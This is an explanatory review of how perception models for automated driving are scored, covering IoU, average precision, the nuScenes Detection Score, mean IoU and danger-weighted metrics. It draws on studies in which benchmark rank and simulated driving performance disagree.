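# When perception benchmark scores diverge from downstream harm in driving systems

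## How perception is scored and how a driving system uses it

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that takes measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and reports the vehicles, people and road surface it finds around the car. The system needs this description before it can decide where to go. The two main kinds of perception model are detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class, and segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar scan.

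Researchers compare perception models on recorded drives that people have labelled by hand. A model scores higher the closer its output comes to the labels, and public leaderboards rank the models by score. It is much less clear what a high rank implies about the path a car using that model would take, or about the chance that the car hits someone.

### One frame through a modular system

Driving systems are traditionally modular, with separate components for perception, planning and steering, each passing its output to the next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a compact system of this kind in simulation, simple enough that a single frame can be followed through it.

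The lidar scans the full circle around the ego vehicle, the car whose perception and planning are being tested, and returns a cloud of points. The detector turns the cloud into boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence between 0 and 1. The system discards boxes with a confidence below 0.3 and duplicates of the same object. A tracker then matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames and estimates each object's speed by dividing the distance between its last two box centres by the time between them. Only objects tracked for four frames in a row reach the planner, which turns perceived objects and a route into an intended path and speed. The planner outputs a short series of waypoints, which a controller converts into steering and throttle.

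Perception errors can grow or shrink on their way to the planner. Suppose the system runs at twenty frames a second and the box for a parked car lands 10 cm further forward than it did one frame earlier. The position error is tiny, but the speed estimate is 0.1 m divided by 0.05 s, so for that frame the planner receives a speed of 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) for a parked car. In contrast, the four-frame rule stops a phantom object (a reported object that does not exist) from reaching the planner if it appears for only two frames, though the rule also delays every real object.

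*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a pipeline in which a segmentation network first sorts each pixel into one of five categories: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object or miscellaneous static. The system uses these labels to estimate its lane and a mask of obstacles. The rule-based planner has five states: follow the road, turn left, turn right, go straight through an intersection, and stop for a hazard. A pedestrian missing from the obstacle mask does not trigger a hazard stop. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

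Training optimises an end-to-end system as a whole for the final driving behaviour, whereas developers of a modular system tune each component for its own goal. In the purest end-to-end form, one network turns raw pixels into steering commands. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis, objects to that form because it is hard to understand how such a network reaches its decisions. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that many influential end-to-end methods keep structured intermediate results such as objects, lanes and maps of occupied space. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals flow through the entire system but which still produces explicit objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed trajectory. According to Understanding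 AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla has replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, and the British company Wayve trains one network for the entire driving task.

A detection score can't be computed for a driving system that doesn't output objects. If a system produces objects alongside other internal signals, the score can measure how accurately it detects the objects, but the system may base its plan partly on information that isn't in any bounding box.

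### The datasets and the simulator

Five resources recur throughout this literature. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, was the first large multi-sensor driving dataset with 3D object labels (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). Cityscapes consists of street images from 50 cities, and 5,000 of the images have careful pixel-level labels (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 3D boxes for 23 classes of object (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). The Waymo Open Dataset is larger, with 1,150 scenes of the same length and around 12 million lidar boxes (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*). CARLA is an open-source simulator in which a system can drive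 through a town among simulated cars and pedestrians, whereas the other four are collections of recordings.

### What counts as a hit

Counting a detector's errors requires a rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects. The most common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a car seen from above is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box is the right size but half a metre too far forward, the two boxes share 3.5 × 2 = 7 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 7 = 9 m². The IoU is then 7/9, or 0.78. If the box is a full metre too far forward, the IoU falls to 6/10, or 0.60.

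On the KITTI benchmark, the first box would count as a hit and the second would not. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's official page, sets the required overlap at 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. A box below the threshold counts as two errors, because the real car is scored as a missed object (a false negative) and the misplaced box as a phantom object (a false positive). A planner might well still have handled a car reported one metre out of place.

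The rule is even harsher for small objects. If a pedestrian takes up half a metre by half a metre, a predicted box that is half a metre off has an IoU of zero, the same as a box in the next street. Caesar and colleagues therefore count a prediction as a hit if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground plane, regardless of overlap.

The choice between IoU and centre-distance matching can change how models rank, even before danger is considered. When Caesar and colleagues applied IoU matching to published detectors, all of them scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked on those classes. With centre-distance matching, the camera-based detector MonoDIS outperformed both lidar-based detectors on bicycles. The Waymo benchmark uses IoU for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and centre distance for signs.

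### Precision, recall and average precision

Once hits are counted, a detector's output can be described by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported. If a detector reports 110 cars where there are 100, and 95 of its reports are correct, its precision is 95/110 ≈ 0.86 and its recall is 95/100 = 0.95.

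Both depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. A lower threshold brings in more real objects along with more phantoms. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a scene holds four real cars and the detector reports five boxes. Accepting them one at a time, the most confident first, gives the following:

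| Boxes accepted | Latest box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real car | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | real car | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | phantom | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | real car | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | phantom | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

At each level of recall, the usual definition takes the best precision available at that level or a higher one. Here that is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the next quarter, and zero over the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth car. The AP is the area under this curve, 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If the detector had been less confident in the first phantom than in any of the three real cars it found, the phantom would not have lowered the AP, which would have been 0.75. AP therefore depends on the detector's confidence in its errors, but not on where the fourth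 car was.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over object classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.45 for pedestrians and 0.36 for cyclists, its mAP would be (0.69 + 0.45 + 0.36)/3 = 0.50. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate and combine AP. KITTI ranks methods by AP for each class separately and samples the precision-recall curve at 40 recall positions. nuScenes averages over ten classes and over four matching distances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Sun and colleagues added a variant called APH to the Waymo benchmark. It weights each hit by heading accuracy, because later components use the heading to predict where the object will go.

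### The nuScenes Detection Score

The main score on the nuScenes leaderboard goes further in the same direction. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the boxes that were hits:

NDS = 1/2 × [mAP + mean over the true-positive errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

There are five such errors: position (in metres), size (1 minus the IoU after aligning the two boxes), heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing (1 minus the accuracy). Each turns into a credit between 0 and 1. The results that Caesar and colleagues published for PointPillars, a lidar detector, and MonoDIS show the arithmetic:

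| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position: error → credit | 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.26 |
| Size: error → credit | 0.29 → 0.71 | 0.26 → 0.74 |
| Heading: error → credit | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| Velocity: error → credit | 0.32 → 0.68 | 1.55 → 0 |
| Attributes: error → credit | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.87 |
| Mean credit | 0.600 | 0.464 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

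The two detectors have nearly the same mAP. Their NDS scores differ, mostly because the camera-based model estimates position and velocity poorly, and a planner needs both. Because NDS caps each error term at 1, a velocity error of 1.55 m/s loses as much credit as one of 15 m/s.

Although PointPillars and MonoDIS tied in mAP, their scores on individual classes differed widely. PointPillars was far better on cars (an AP of 68.4% against 47.8%) and pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%), but it scored only 1.1% on bicycles, against 24.5% for MonoDIS. That weakness matters for a vehicle that shares the road with cyclists, and neither mAP nor NDS reveals it.

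### Mean IoU

For segmentation, IoU itself is the score. For each class it is TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly, FP the pixels that it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN the pixels of the class that it labelled as something else. Cordts and colleagues add these counts up over the whole test set. The mean IoU is the average over classes, 19 of them in Cityscapes. With three classes it might look like this:

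- Road: 3,800 correct pixels, 100 false positives, 100 false negatives; IoU = 3,800/4,000 = 0.95.
- Car: 800, 100 and 100; IoU = 800/1,000 = 0.80.
- Pedestrian: 30, 15 and 15; IoU = 30/60 = 0.50.

The mean IoU is 2.25/3 = 0.75. Pedestrians make up about 1% of the pixels and a third of the score, so averaging over classes protects small classes to some extent, but it doesn't protect small objects within a class. Cordts and colleagues warned that IoU is biased toward objects that cover a large part of the image, and they proposed a second score, iIoU, that adjusts for the size of individual objects. When they halved the resolution of the true labels and scored the result as if it were a prediction, IoU hardly changed, while iIoU clearly dropped.

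Within each class, the ordinary mean IoU gives more weight to objects that fill a large part of the image. This is a flaw when judging labels, but less obviously one for driving, because those objects are mostly the ones close to the camera. However, the score favours nearby objects only because it counts pixels, so it gives just as much extra weight to a large parked car at the roadside.

### Open loop, closed loop and correlation

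All the scores described so far are open-loop, meaning they are computed from the system's outputs on recorded driving, where those outputs cannot affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions change the situations it meets. If it brakes too late, for example, it then has to deal with being too close to the car ahead.

Some evaluations fall between open loop and closed loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares evaluations by what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In open-loop evaluation, both the other road users' movements and the observations come from the log. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms control the other road users and a simulator generates the observations. DriveE2E also generates the observations but replays recorded paths for the other road users, so the traffic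 is realistic but doesn't react to the ego vehicle.

Open-loop scores are popular largely because they are quick to compute. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute them for a detector, but three days to test the same detector in closed loop on a set of simulated routes with one graphics card. Closed-loop results also have weaknesses. Simulated traffic may behave unrealistically, and on real roads a good system fails so rarely that measuring its failures takes a very large number of miles.

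Researchers usually use a correlation to test whether the perception score, which is easier to obtain, predicts the driving score. Pearson's coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures only how closely the two scores agree on the order of the models. For n models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

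Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ a good deal. For example, if five detectors have mAPs of 20, 40, 70, 71 and 72, and driving scores of 10, 30, 62, 61 and 60, Pearson's coefficient is 0.998 but Spearman's is 0.6, because mAP ranks the top three detectors in the reverse order of their driving scores. Someone could rely on mAP here to choose between a poor detector and a good one, but using it to choose among the top three would mean picking the one with the lowest driving score.

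Leaderboards tend to resemble the top end of this example. On KITTI's list for cars, the top hundred methods score between 94.77% and 98.06% AP. Some of that order is probably noise. Fong and colleagues correlated published 3D detectors' results on the validation and test splits of the same dataset. Pearson's coefficient was 0.997 for nuScenes, 0.898 for Waymo and 0.824 for KITTI. An imperfect correlation between splits limits how closely a score can correlate with anything further downstream.

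### The argument that accuracy scores mislead

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 cars, and each detects 95 of them with no false positives. Detector A misses five cars parked far away, while detector B misses five cars in the lane ahead. Both have a recall of 0.95, a precision of 1.00 and an AP of 0.95, and if their boxes are equally accurate, they also have the same NDS. The planner would most likely choose the same path with detector A as with perfect perception, but with detector B it would plan to drive through a space occupied by a car.

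Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, made the case in much these terms, contrasting a distant parked car with one that brakes hard just in front. It applies to phantoms as well. A detector that always reports a phantom directly ahead of the ego vehicle gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports a phantom 30 m behind it, they pointed out. The remedy they had in mind was to rank perception models by how well they enable driving. Spelled out, the argument runs:

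1. Standard accuracy scores count errors alike, wherever the object is and whatever it is doing.
2. Errors differ greatly in the danger they create for the ego vehicle and for people.
3. Therefore the scores misrank models: they place model A above model B although B leads to better or safer driving.
4. Therefore a task-aware metric, a perception score that weights errors by their expected effect on driving, would rank the models better.
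5. Therefore benchmarks should adopt such a metric.

The first premise is only roughly true. mAP weights errors by the detector's confidence and, because it averages over classes, by class rarity. Where bicycles are scarce, one missed bicycle lowers the score far more than one missed car. KITTI doesn't count objects that appear very small in the image, which excludes many distant ones. Still, none of these weights was chosen to track danger in the scene at hand, and this narrower claim is enough for the argument to continue.

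The second premise is hard to dispute, but the step to misranking is weaker. Counting errors alike makes misranking possible, and Philion and colleagues were careful to say only that higher accuracy "is not guaranteed to lead to safer driving". How common misranking is remains an empirical question, and detectors like B may be rare. In nuScenes, an object at 3 m can contain up to 12,000 lidar points, and one at 80 m up to 100. Nearby cars are easier to find, so most detectors probably miss mainly distant ones. If their errors all follow much the same pattern, a plain count and a danger-weighted count will rank the detectors in the same order.

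Even if accuracy scores misrank models, a task-aware metric may not rank them better. Such a metric needs weights, from a formula or from a planner, and the weights can be wrong. In 2023 Schreier and colleagues noted that none of the earlier proposals they reviewed had included quantitative evidence that the new metric reflected driving performance better than mAP. Adopting such a metric for a benchmark requires still more evidence, because a benchmark ranks detectors for people who will connect them to many different planners, which may depend on different objects.

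## Segmentation accuracy and driving success in simulation

Researchers can test directly whether a higher segmentation accuracy score means better driving, because a driving network can take a label map as its input instead of a camera image. They can alter the map and count how many trips the car completes.

Label maps help a driving network generalise to new places. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the game's autopilot. Some networks received only the camera image, and others also received true maps of object class, depth, motion and surface colour. On streets that were not in the training data, the full set of maps roughly doubled the success rate, with segmentation and depth contributing most. Maps predicted by a small network still gave a clear improvement despite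 their errors, and an image-only network of the same design needed about ten times as much driving data to match that performance. On the training streets, every version succeeded almost every time, with or without maps.

That experiment compared driving with maps to driving without them, so it didn't test whether more accurate maps improve driving. A driver could benefit greatly from a rough map without improving further when mean IoU rises by another five points.

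### Cheap labels against expensive ones

*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) examines how good the segmentation map has to be for driving. The system has two stages. A segmentation network turns the camera image into a label map, and a driving network turns that map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left" into steering and throttle. The driving network learned to imitate the CARLA autopilot from about ten hours of its driving in one town. The system was tested on the NoCrash benchmark in a second town and in unfamiliar weather. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. Traffic is absent, regular (65 other road users) or dense (220).

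The car completed 50% of its trips when 14 classes were labelled on 6,400 images. The simulator supplied the labels, but Behl and colleagues estimated that people would need about 7,500 hours to draw them, at 300 seconds per class per image. The version that needed the least labelling time used six classes on 1,600 images, with plain boxes instead of outlines for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The estimated labelling time fell to 50 hours, and the car completed 58% of its trips, averaged over five training runs that ranged from 55% to 61%.

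Boxes are poor segmentations because they include background, so if a pedestrian fills 60% of the tightest box around them, even a perfect box has an IoU of only 0.60. Yet driving models that received boxes did about as well overall as those that received outlines from the same number of images, and better in traffic. Behl and colleagues suspect that clean rectangles are easier to learn from than the noisy outlines a segmentation network produces. Cutting the number of images from 6,400 to 1,600 made no significant difference to driving performance, and cutting it to 400 reduced performance slightly.

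### One class out of fourteen

Behl and colleagues also gave driving models perfect segmentation labels and reduced the number of classes. Cutting the classes from fourteen to seven raised success at every traffic level, partly because the fourteen-class model was overcautious and ran out of time more often. Dropping the sidewalk class too, leaving six, changed little in empty towns and regular traffic. When they then merged lane markings into the road class, overall success fell from 67% to 29%.

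Losing lane markings would barely lower mean IoU. Suppose a benchmark scores all fourteen classes, and network A labels everything perfectly except that it labels lane markings as road. Its IoU for lane markings is 0. If markings cover 2% of the road surface, its IoU for road is 0.98, and its mean IoU is (12 + 0.98 + 0)/14 = 0.93, about 7 points below a perfect score. Network B labels the six useful classes perfectly but lumps the other eight together, so its mean IoU is at most 7/14 = 0.50, more than 40 points below A's. Drivers using B's maps completed 67% of their trips. No drivers used A's maps, but those using B's maps without the lane markings completed 29%.

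The example is extreme, since a real network that loses every lane marking will probably make many other mistakes. Behl and colleagues varied labels and classes and did not plot mean IoU against driving success. They also retrained the driver for each kind of map, so it could adapt to the map's faults. This makes the lane-marking result more convincing, because even a driver trained without markings could not make up for their absence. The results for cheap labels are less convincing, because a finished planner might cope badly if its usual map were replaced with a rougher one. The simulator is an old version of CARLA, whose own autopilot completed only 45% of trips in dense traffic under the test conditions.

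### The same driver with different maps

Few experiments keep the driver fixed and vary only the map, so there is little direct evidence on whether mean IoU misranks maps. The closest test is a small study, *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto, 2026), which trained one driver on true bird's-eye-view maps and then replaced those maps with the output of five different networks. The driver used the map's road, planned route and lane boundary layers. It made five trips in each of two CARLA towns, and each trip ended at the destination or at the first infraction.

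| Source of the map | Mean IoU on recordings from Town 2 | Distance completed in Town 2 | Distance completed in Town 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 1.00 | 604 m | 598 m |
| Transformer, three layers | 0.67 | 27 m | 159 m |
| Transformer, six layers, rare manoeuvres weighted up | 0.57 | 106 m | 261 m |
| U-Net, three layers | 0.56 | 22 m | 115 m |
| Transformer, six layers | 0.55 | 52 m | 151 m |
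| Transformer, six layers, smaller dataset | 0.45 | 28 m | 120 m |

The network with the highest mean IoU ranked fourth of five for driving in Town 2 and second in Town 1, where the networks had trained. Across the five networks, Spearman's coefficient between the two Town 2 columns is −0.1. The network trained with extra weight on rare steering and throttle actions, such as those in curves and at junctions, produced the best driving in both towns. It was also the only one whose maps allowed the car to complete a trip without an infraction, which happened once.

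Dos Santos and colleagues attribute the mismatch to where the errors occur. Most of a route is straight, so straight road dominates the average IoU, but the cars failed mostly at curves and junctions. In Town 2, the weighted network's IoU for the route layer averaged 0.67, but it was 0.16 at one junction where the car failed to turn left.

Each network made only ten trips, and there was no traffic. Three of the five networks had results between 22 and 28 m in Town 2, so their order means nothing. The most accurate network had also trained on a smaller dataset without deliberate steering errors. It may have failed because the car drifted into positions unlike anything in its training data, a weakness that recordings of good driving would not reveal. Still, mean IoU misranked the networks, and someone who chose by it would have picked a network that drove about a quarter as far in the unfamiliar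 town as the best one.

### Planners that draw a map on the side

Some end-to-end planners produce a bird's-eye-view map as a by-product, so researchers can compare the map's accuracy with the quality of the plan. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a planner called TransFuser. During training, they pushed TransFuser's internal features towards those of a large pretrained vision model, and they repeated this with five such models. They scored the plans from 0 to 100 on a benchmark that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

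Mean IoU and the planning score moved together over a wide range. The unmodified planner had a mean IoU of 36.4 and a planning score of 83.6. Pushing its features towards a random, untrained model lowered the scores to 30.7 and 82.0, while pushing them towards any of the five pretrained models raised both. But the two scores did not agree among the five pretrained versions. The one with the highest mean IoU (39.4) had the lowest planning score (88.8), and the one with the lowest mean IoU (36.9) scored 89.0. The five planning scores were within half a point of each other, so there was little difference for mean IoU to predict. It is more telling that the version with a mean IoU of 36.9 beat the unmodified planner by 5.4 points in planning but only half a point in mean IoU.

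One result does favour mean IoU. When the researchers removed the training on maps and object detection, the planning scores varied more, ranging from 86.4 to 89.1, and their order broadly followed the map accuracy measured earlier. Map accuracy may therefore indicate how much useful information a pretrained model offers, even if the planner doesn't use the map. The maps were poor, though, with an IoU for pedestrians close to zero in every version.

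Segmentation can also improve a planner that produces no map. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation network during training to remove information about sky, vegetation and buildings from a planner's image features. This raised planning scores for all six planners they tried, by 0.31 to 1.01 points. Simply masking out the background gave no gain, because the image encoder had already mixed background information into the features for everything else.

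### When the reference labels are the problem

Occupancy prediction extends segmentation to three dimensions. The network divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and predicts whether each is occupied and by what. The usual scores are again IoU and mean IoU, but the reference labels come from lidar, which registers only surfaces. The review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) points out that these labels represent a car as a hollow shell one cell thick, so if a network places the rear of a car one cell too far away, the IoU for that surface is zero.

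*Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests occupancy maps as input to a simple planner adapted from UniAD, an end-to-end driving network. In the setting that included cells hidden from the sensors, the planner produced better plans from the diffusion model's predictions than from the reference labels, even though the labels have an IoU of 1 by definition. This is likely because the model filled in parts of the scene that the labels left empty.

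### Weighting segmentation errors by danger

If mean IoU gives too much weight to errors that matter little for driving, the obvious remedy is to change the weights. *Driving in the Occupancy World* (2024) gives more weight to occupancy predictions for the near future because they matter more for planning. Other proposals weight errors by class, position in the image or which class is mistaken for which.

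Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, a dataset of Indian roads in bad weather, proposed a score called Safe mIoU. It arranges the classes in a tree with four levels and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the true and predicted class. For an important class c:

Safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − sum over wrong classes s of [distance(c, s)/4 × share(c, s)]

Here share(c, s) is the number of pixels of class c that the network labelled s, divided by the number that are truly c or predicted as c. Suppose a network labels 60 of a truck's 100 pixels correctly and the other 40 as bus, with no false positives. The plain IoU is 0.60. The distance from truck to bus is 1, so the safe IoU is 0.60 − 1/4 × 0.40 = 0.50. If the network instead mislabels 40 of a motorcycle's 100 pixels as sidewalk, again with no false positives, the plain IoU is still 0.60, but the distance is 3 and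 the safe IoU is 0.60 − 3/4 × 0.40 = 0.30.

On the whole test set, Shaik and colleagues' network had a mean IoU of 64% and a Safe mIoU of 51%. For people in rain, the corresponding scores were 48% and 15%. The Safe mIoU formula only subtracts, so any imperfect network will tend to score lower on it, whereas Shaik and colleagues interpret such drops as dangerous errors that mean IoU missed. They tested only one network design, so it is unclear whether Safe mIoU would rank designs differently, and they did not test Safe mIoU against driving. Safe mIoU also uses distance in a tree of classes as a crude proxy for danger. Mistaking a person for road counts the same as mistaking road for a person, although the former can hide a pedestrian and the latter may only cause needless braking.

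*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) proposes judging segmentation errors by their position and clustering. The paper calculates that at 50 m one pixel of a typical camera image covers less than a centimetre, so scattered errors are probably harmless, while a clump of them in the car's path could hide something. The method first discards errors outside a critical region of the image. It then discards errors along the edge of an object if the network predicted the class on the other side of the edge, on the assumption that the planner keeps a safety margin. Finally, it slides a square window over the image and returns "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a set limit, such as 20%. Cheng and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes images but not on a driving system.

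Only one proposal here has driving results, and it weights errors by their severity during training. In *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Liu, Zhang and colleagues multiply the probability a network assigns to each wrong class by the severity of that confusion. If a network gives a car pixel a 60% chance of being car and a 40% chance of being bus, and the severity is 1, the loss is 0.4. If the 40% goes to road instead, with a severity of 3, the loss is 1.2. The standard loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is the same in both cases.

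In the CARLA simulator, an independent driving system travelled 12.4 km per collision with a standard segmentation network, 15.7 km with one that Liu and colleagues had trained using a weight for each class, and 20.7 km with one trained using severity weights. Mean IoU on Cityscapes, measured with a different network, also rose, from 57.0% to 65.7% with class weights and 67.4% with severity weights. Mean IoU alone would therefore have ranked the three training methods in the same order as the driving test. To test whether severity matters beyond accuracy, researchers would have to connect the same planner to two networks that have equal mean IoU but differ in how severe their mistakes are.

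## Metrics that weight errors by danger to the vehicle

A severity weight for segmentation depends on someone's judgement of how bad it is to mistake, say, a car for road. Detection errors allow a more physical measure, because a missed car's true position and speed determine how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to avoid it.

### How hard the car would have to brake

Suppose an object is R metres ahead, the ego vehicle is closing on it at a speed Δv, and the system takes t seconds to react. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by Δv × t. The car then has to lose its entire closing speed in the distance that remains. Braking at a constant rate a removes a speed Δv over a distance of Δv²/(2a), so the required deceleration is

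a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, build their metrics on this formula, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If the detector on a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) misses a stationary car in its lane, recall counts the miss the same whether the car is 50 m or 15 m away, but the braking needed to avoid it differs. At 50 m, the vehicle must brake at 14²/(2 × (50 − 4.2)) = 2.1 m/s², just above what Kaul and colleagues class as comfortable. At 15 m, it must brake at 14²/(2 × (15 − 4.2)) = 9.1 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that they treat as the limit of a car's brakes.

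Closing speed matters even more than distance, because the formula squares it. If the car 15 m ahead is driving at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the required braking drops to 0.6 m/s². Lateral position also matters, but the formula leaves it out by assuming that the object is in the ego vehicle's path. A car parked at the kerb 15 m ahead requires no braking if the ego vehicle will pass it with room to spare.

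The harmless miss in the example becomes the dangerous one if it lasts long enough. A detector that misses the car at 50 m and finds it in the next frame has done almost no harm. But at 14 m/s the ego vehicle covers 35 m in 2.5 s, so if the detector keeps missing the car for that long, the car is still undetected at 15 m. Processing delay has a similar effect because it adds to the reaction time. An extra 0.2 s raises the required braking from 2.1 to 2.3 m/s² at 50 m, but from 9.1 to 12.3 m/s² at 15 m, which is more than the brakes can deliver.

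A phantom object 15 m ahead prompts the same emergency stop as a real one, but there is nothing to hit, so the danger is being hit from behind. Adding misses and phantoms together in one metric requires choosing how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. Most of the proposals below either make that choice by hand or score the two errors separately.

### Weighting by distance

The simplest approach is to give nearby objects more weight. In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021), Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo and Google calculate precision and recall with each object weighted by 1/d³, where d is its distance from the ego vehicle. A car 5 m away counts a thousand times as much as one 50 m away. The weight doesn't depend on direction or speed, so a car 10 m behind counts as much as one 10 m ahead.

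Deng and colleagues also changed the rule for what counts as a hit. Their Support Distance Error (SDE) replaces overlap with two distances that a planner needs: how far ahead the nearest part of the object is, and how far it is to the side of the ego vehicle's line of travel. The SDE is the larger of the errors in these two distances, and a prediction is a hit if its SDE is below 20 cm. Suppose a car ahead is 4 m long and the predicted box has the right near end but is a metre too short at the far end. The IoU is 0.75, but the SDE is zero because the ego vehicle would stop in the same place. If the box has the right size but sits half a metre too far forward, the IoU is slightly better, at 0.78, but the SDE is 50 cm, so the prediction is a miss. The SDE can also be calculated for a later moment by moving the predicted shape along the object's true path and measuring it against the ego vehicle's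 future position.

To compare SDE with IoU, Deng and colleagues looked for near-collisions in the Waymo Open Dataset. They enlarged the ego vehicle by 80% and recorded every case in which an object's true shape or the detector's box overlapped it. When both overlapped it, mean IoU was 0.903. When only one did, meaning the detector had raised a false alarm or missed a real overlap, mean IoU was 0.904. Mean IoU therefore didn't distinguish the correct cases from the wrong ones, whereas mean SDE was 11 cm for the correct cases and 16 cm for the wrong ones. The test is somewhat circular, since both SDE and the overlap check depend on where the object's nearest edge is. It also didn't include a planner acting on the boxes. Schreier and colleagues later ran a harder test of whether higher inverse-distance AP goes with fewer collisions in simulation.

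Combining the new matching rule with the distance weights changed the ranking of four lidar detectors as follows:

| Detector | AP with IoU matching | Inverse-distance AP with SDE matching |
|---|---|---|
| 5F-MVF++ | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| MVF++ | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| PV-RCNN | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| PointPillars | 0.720 | 0.817 |

PointPillars, a light and simple detector, ranks last by a wide margin on ordinary average precision (AP) but overtakes PV-RCNN on the metric that weights errors by danger to the vehicle. PointPillars is weak mainly at long range, which lowers its ordinary AP considerably because most objects are far away. The two best detectors rank the same on both metrics.

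Deng and colleagues also found that using bounding boxes limits accuracy. Within 5 m of the ego vehicle, PV-RCNN's boxes had a mean SDE of 10.7 cm, but even hand-labelled boxes had a mean SDE of 5.9 cm, because real cars have rounded corners. A detector that matched the labels perfectly would still misplace the edges of nearby cars by several centimetres.

### Adding speed and direction

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, take motion into account with what they call the Object Criticality Model. It assumes that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, and uses three quantities: how far apart they are now, how close they will come, and how long that will take. Each quantity x becomes a score of 1 − x²/Z², where Z is a limit chosen by the user, and the score is 0 beyond that limit. The three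 scores then combine into the object's criticality:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing distance)(1 − κ_time)

Suppose the limits are 30 m for distance, 20 m for closest approach and 8 s for time to closest approach. A car 25 m away that is driving off scores 0.31 for distance and zero for the other two, so its criticality is 0.31. A car at the same distance that will pass within 5 m in 4 s scores 0.31, 0.94 and 0.75, which combine to 0.99. Missing the approaching car lowers recall about three times as much as missing the other. False detections likewise lower precision according to their criticality, and the area under the resulting precision-recall curve is called critical average precision.

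The scores combine so that a single high score makes the total high. An oncoming car in the next lane that will pass 3.5 m away scores 0.97 for passing distance, so its criticality is at least 0.97, even though cars routinely pass this way without incident. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations include a line of cars driving straight past the ego vehicle with passing-distance scores close to 1.

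They applied the model to nine detectors' results for cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with a matching distance of 4 m.

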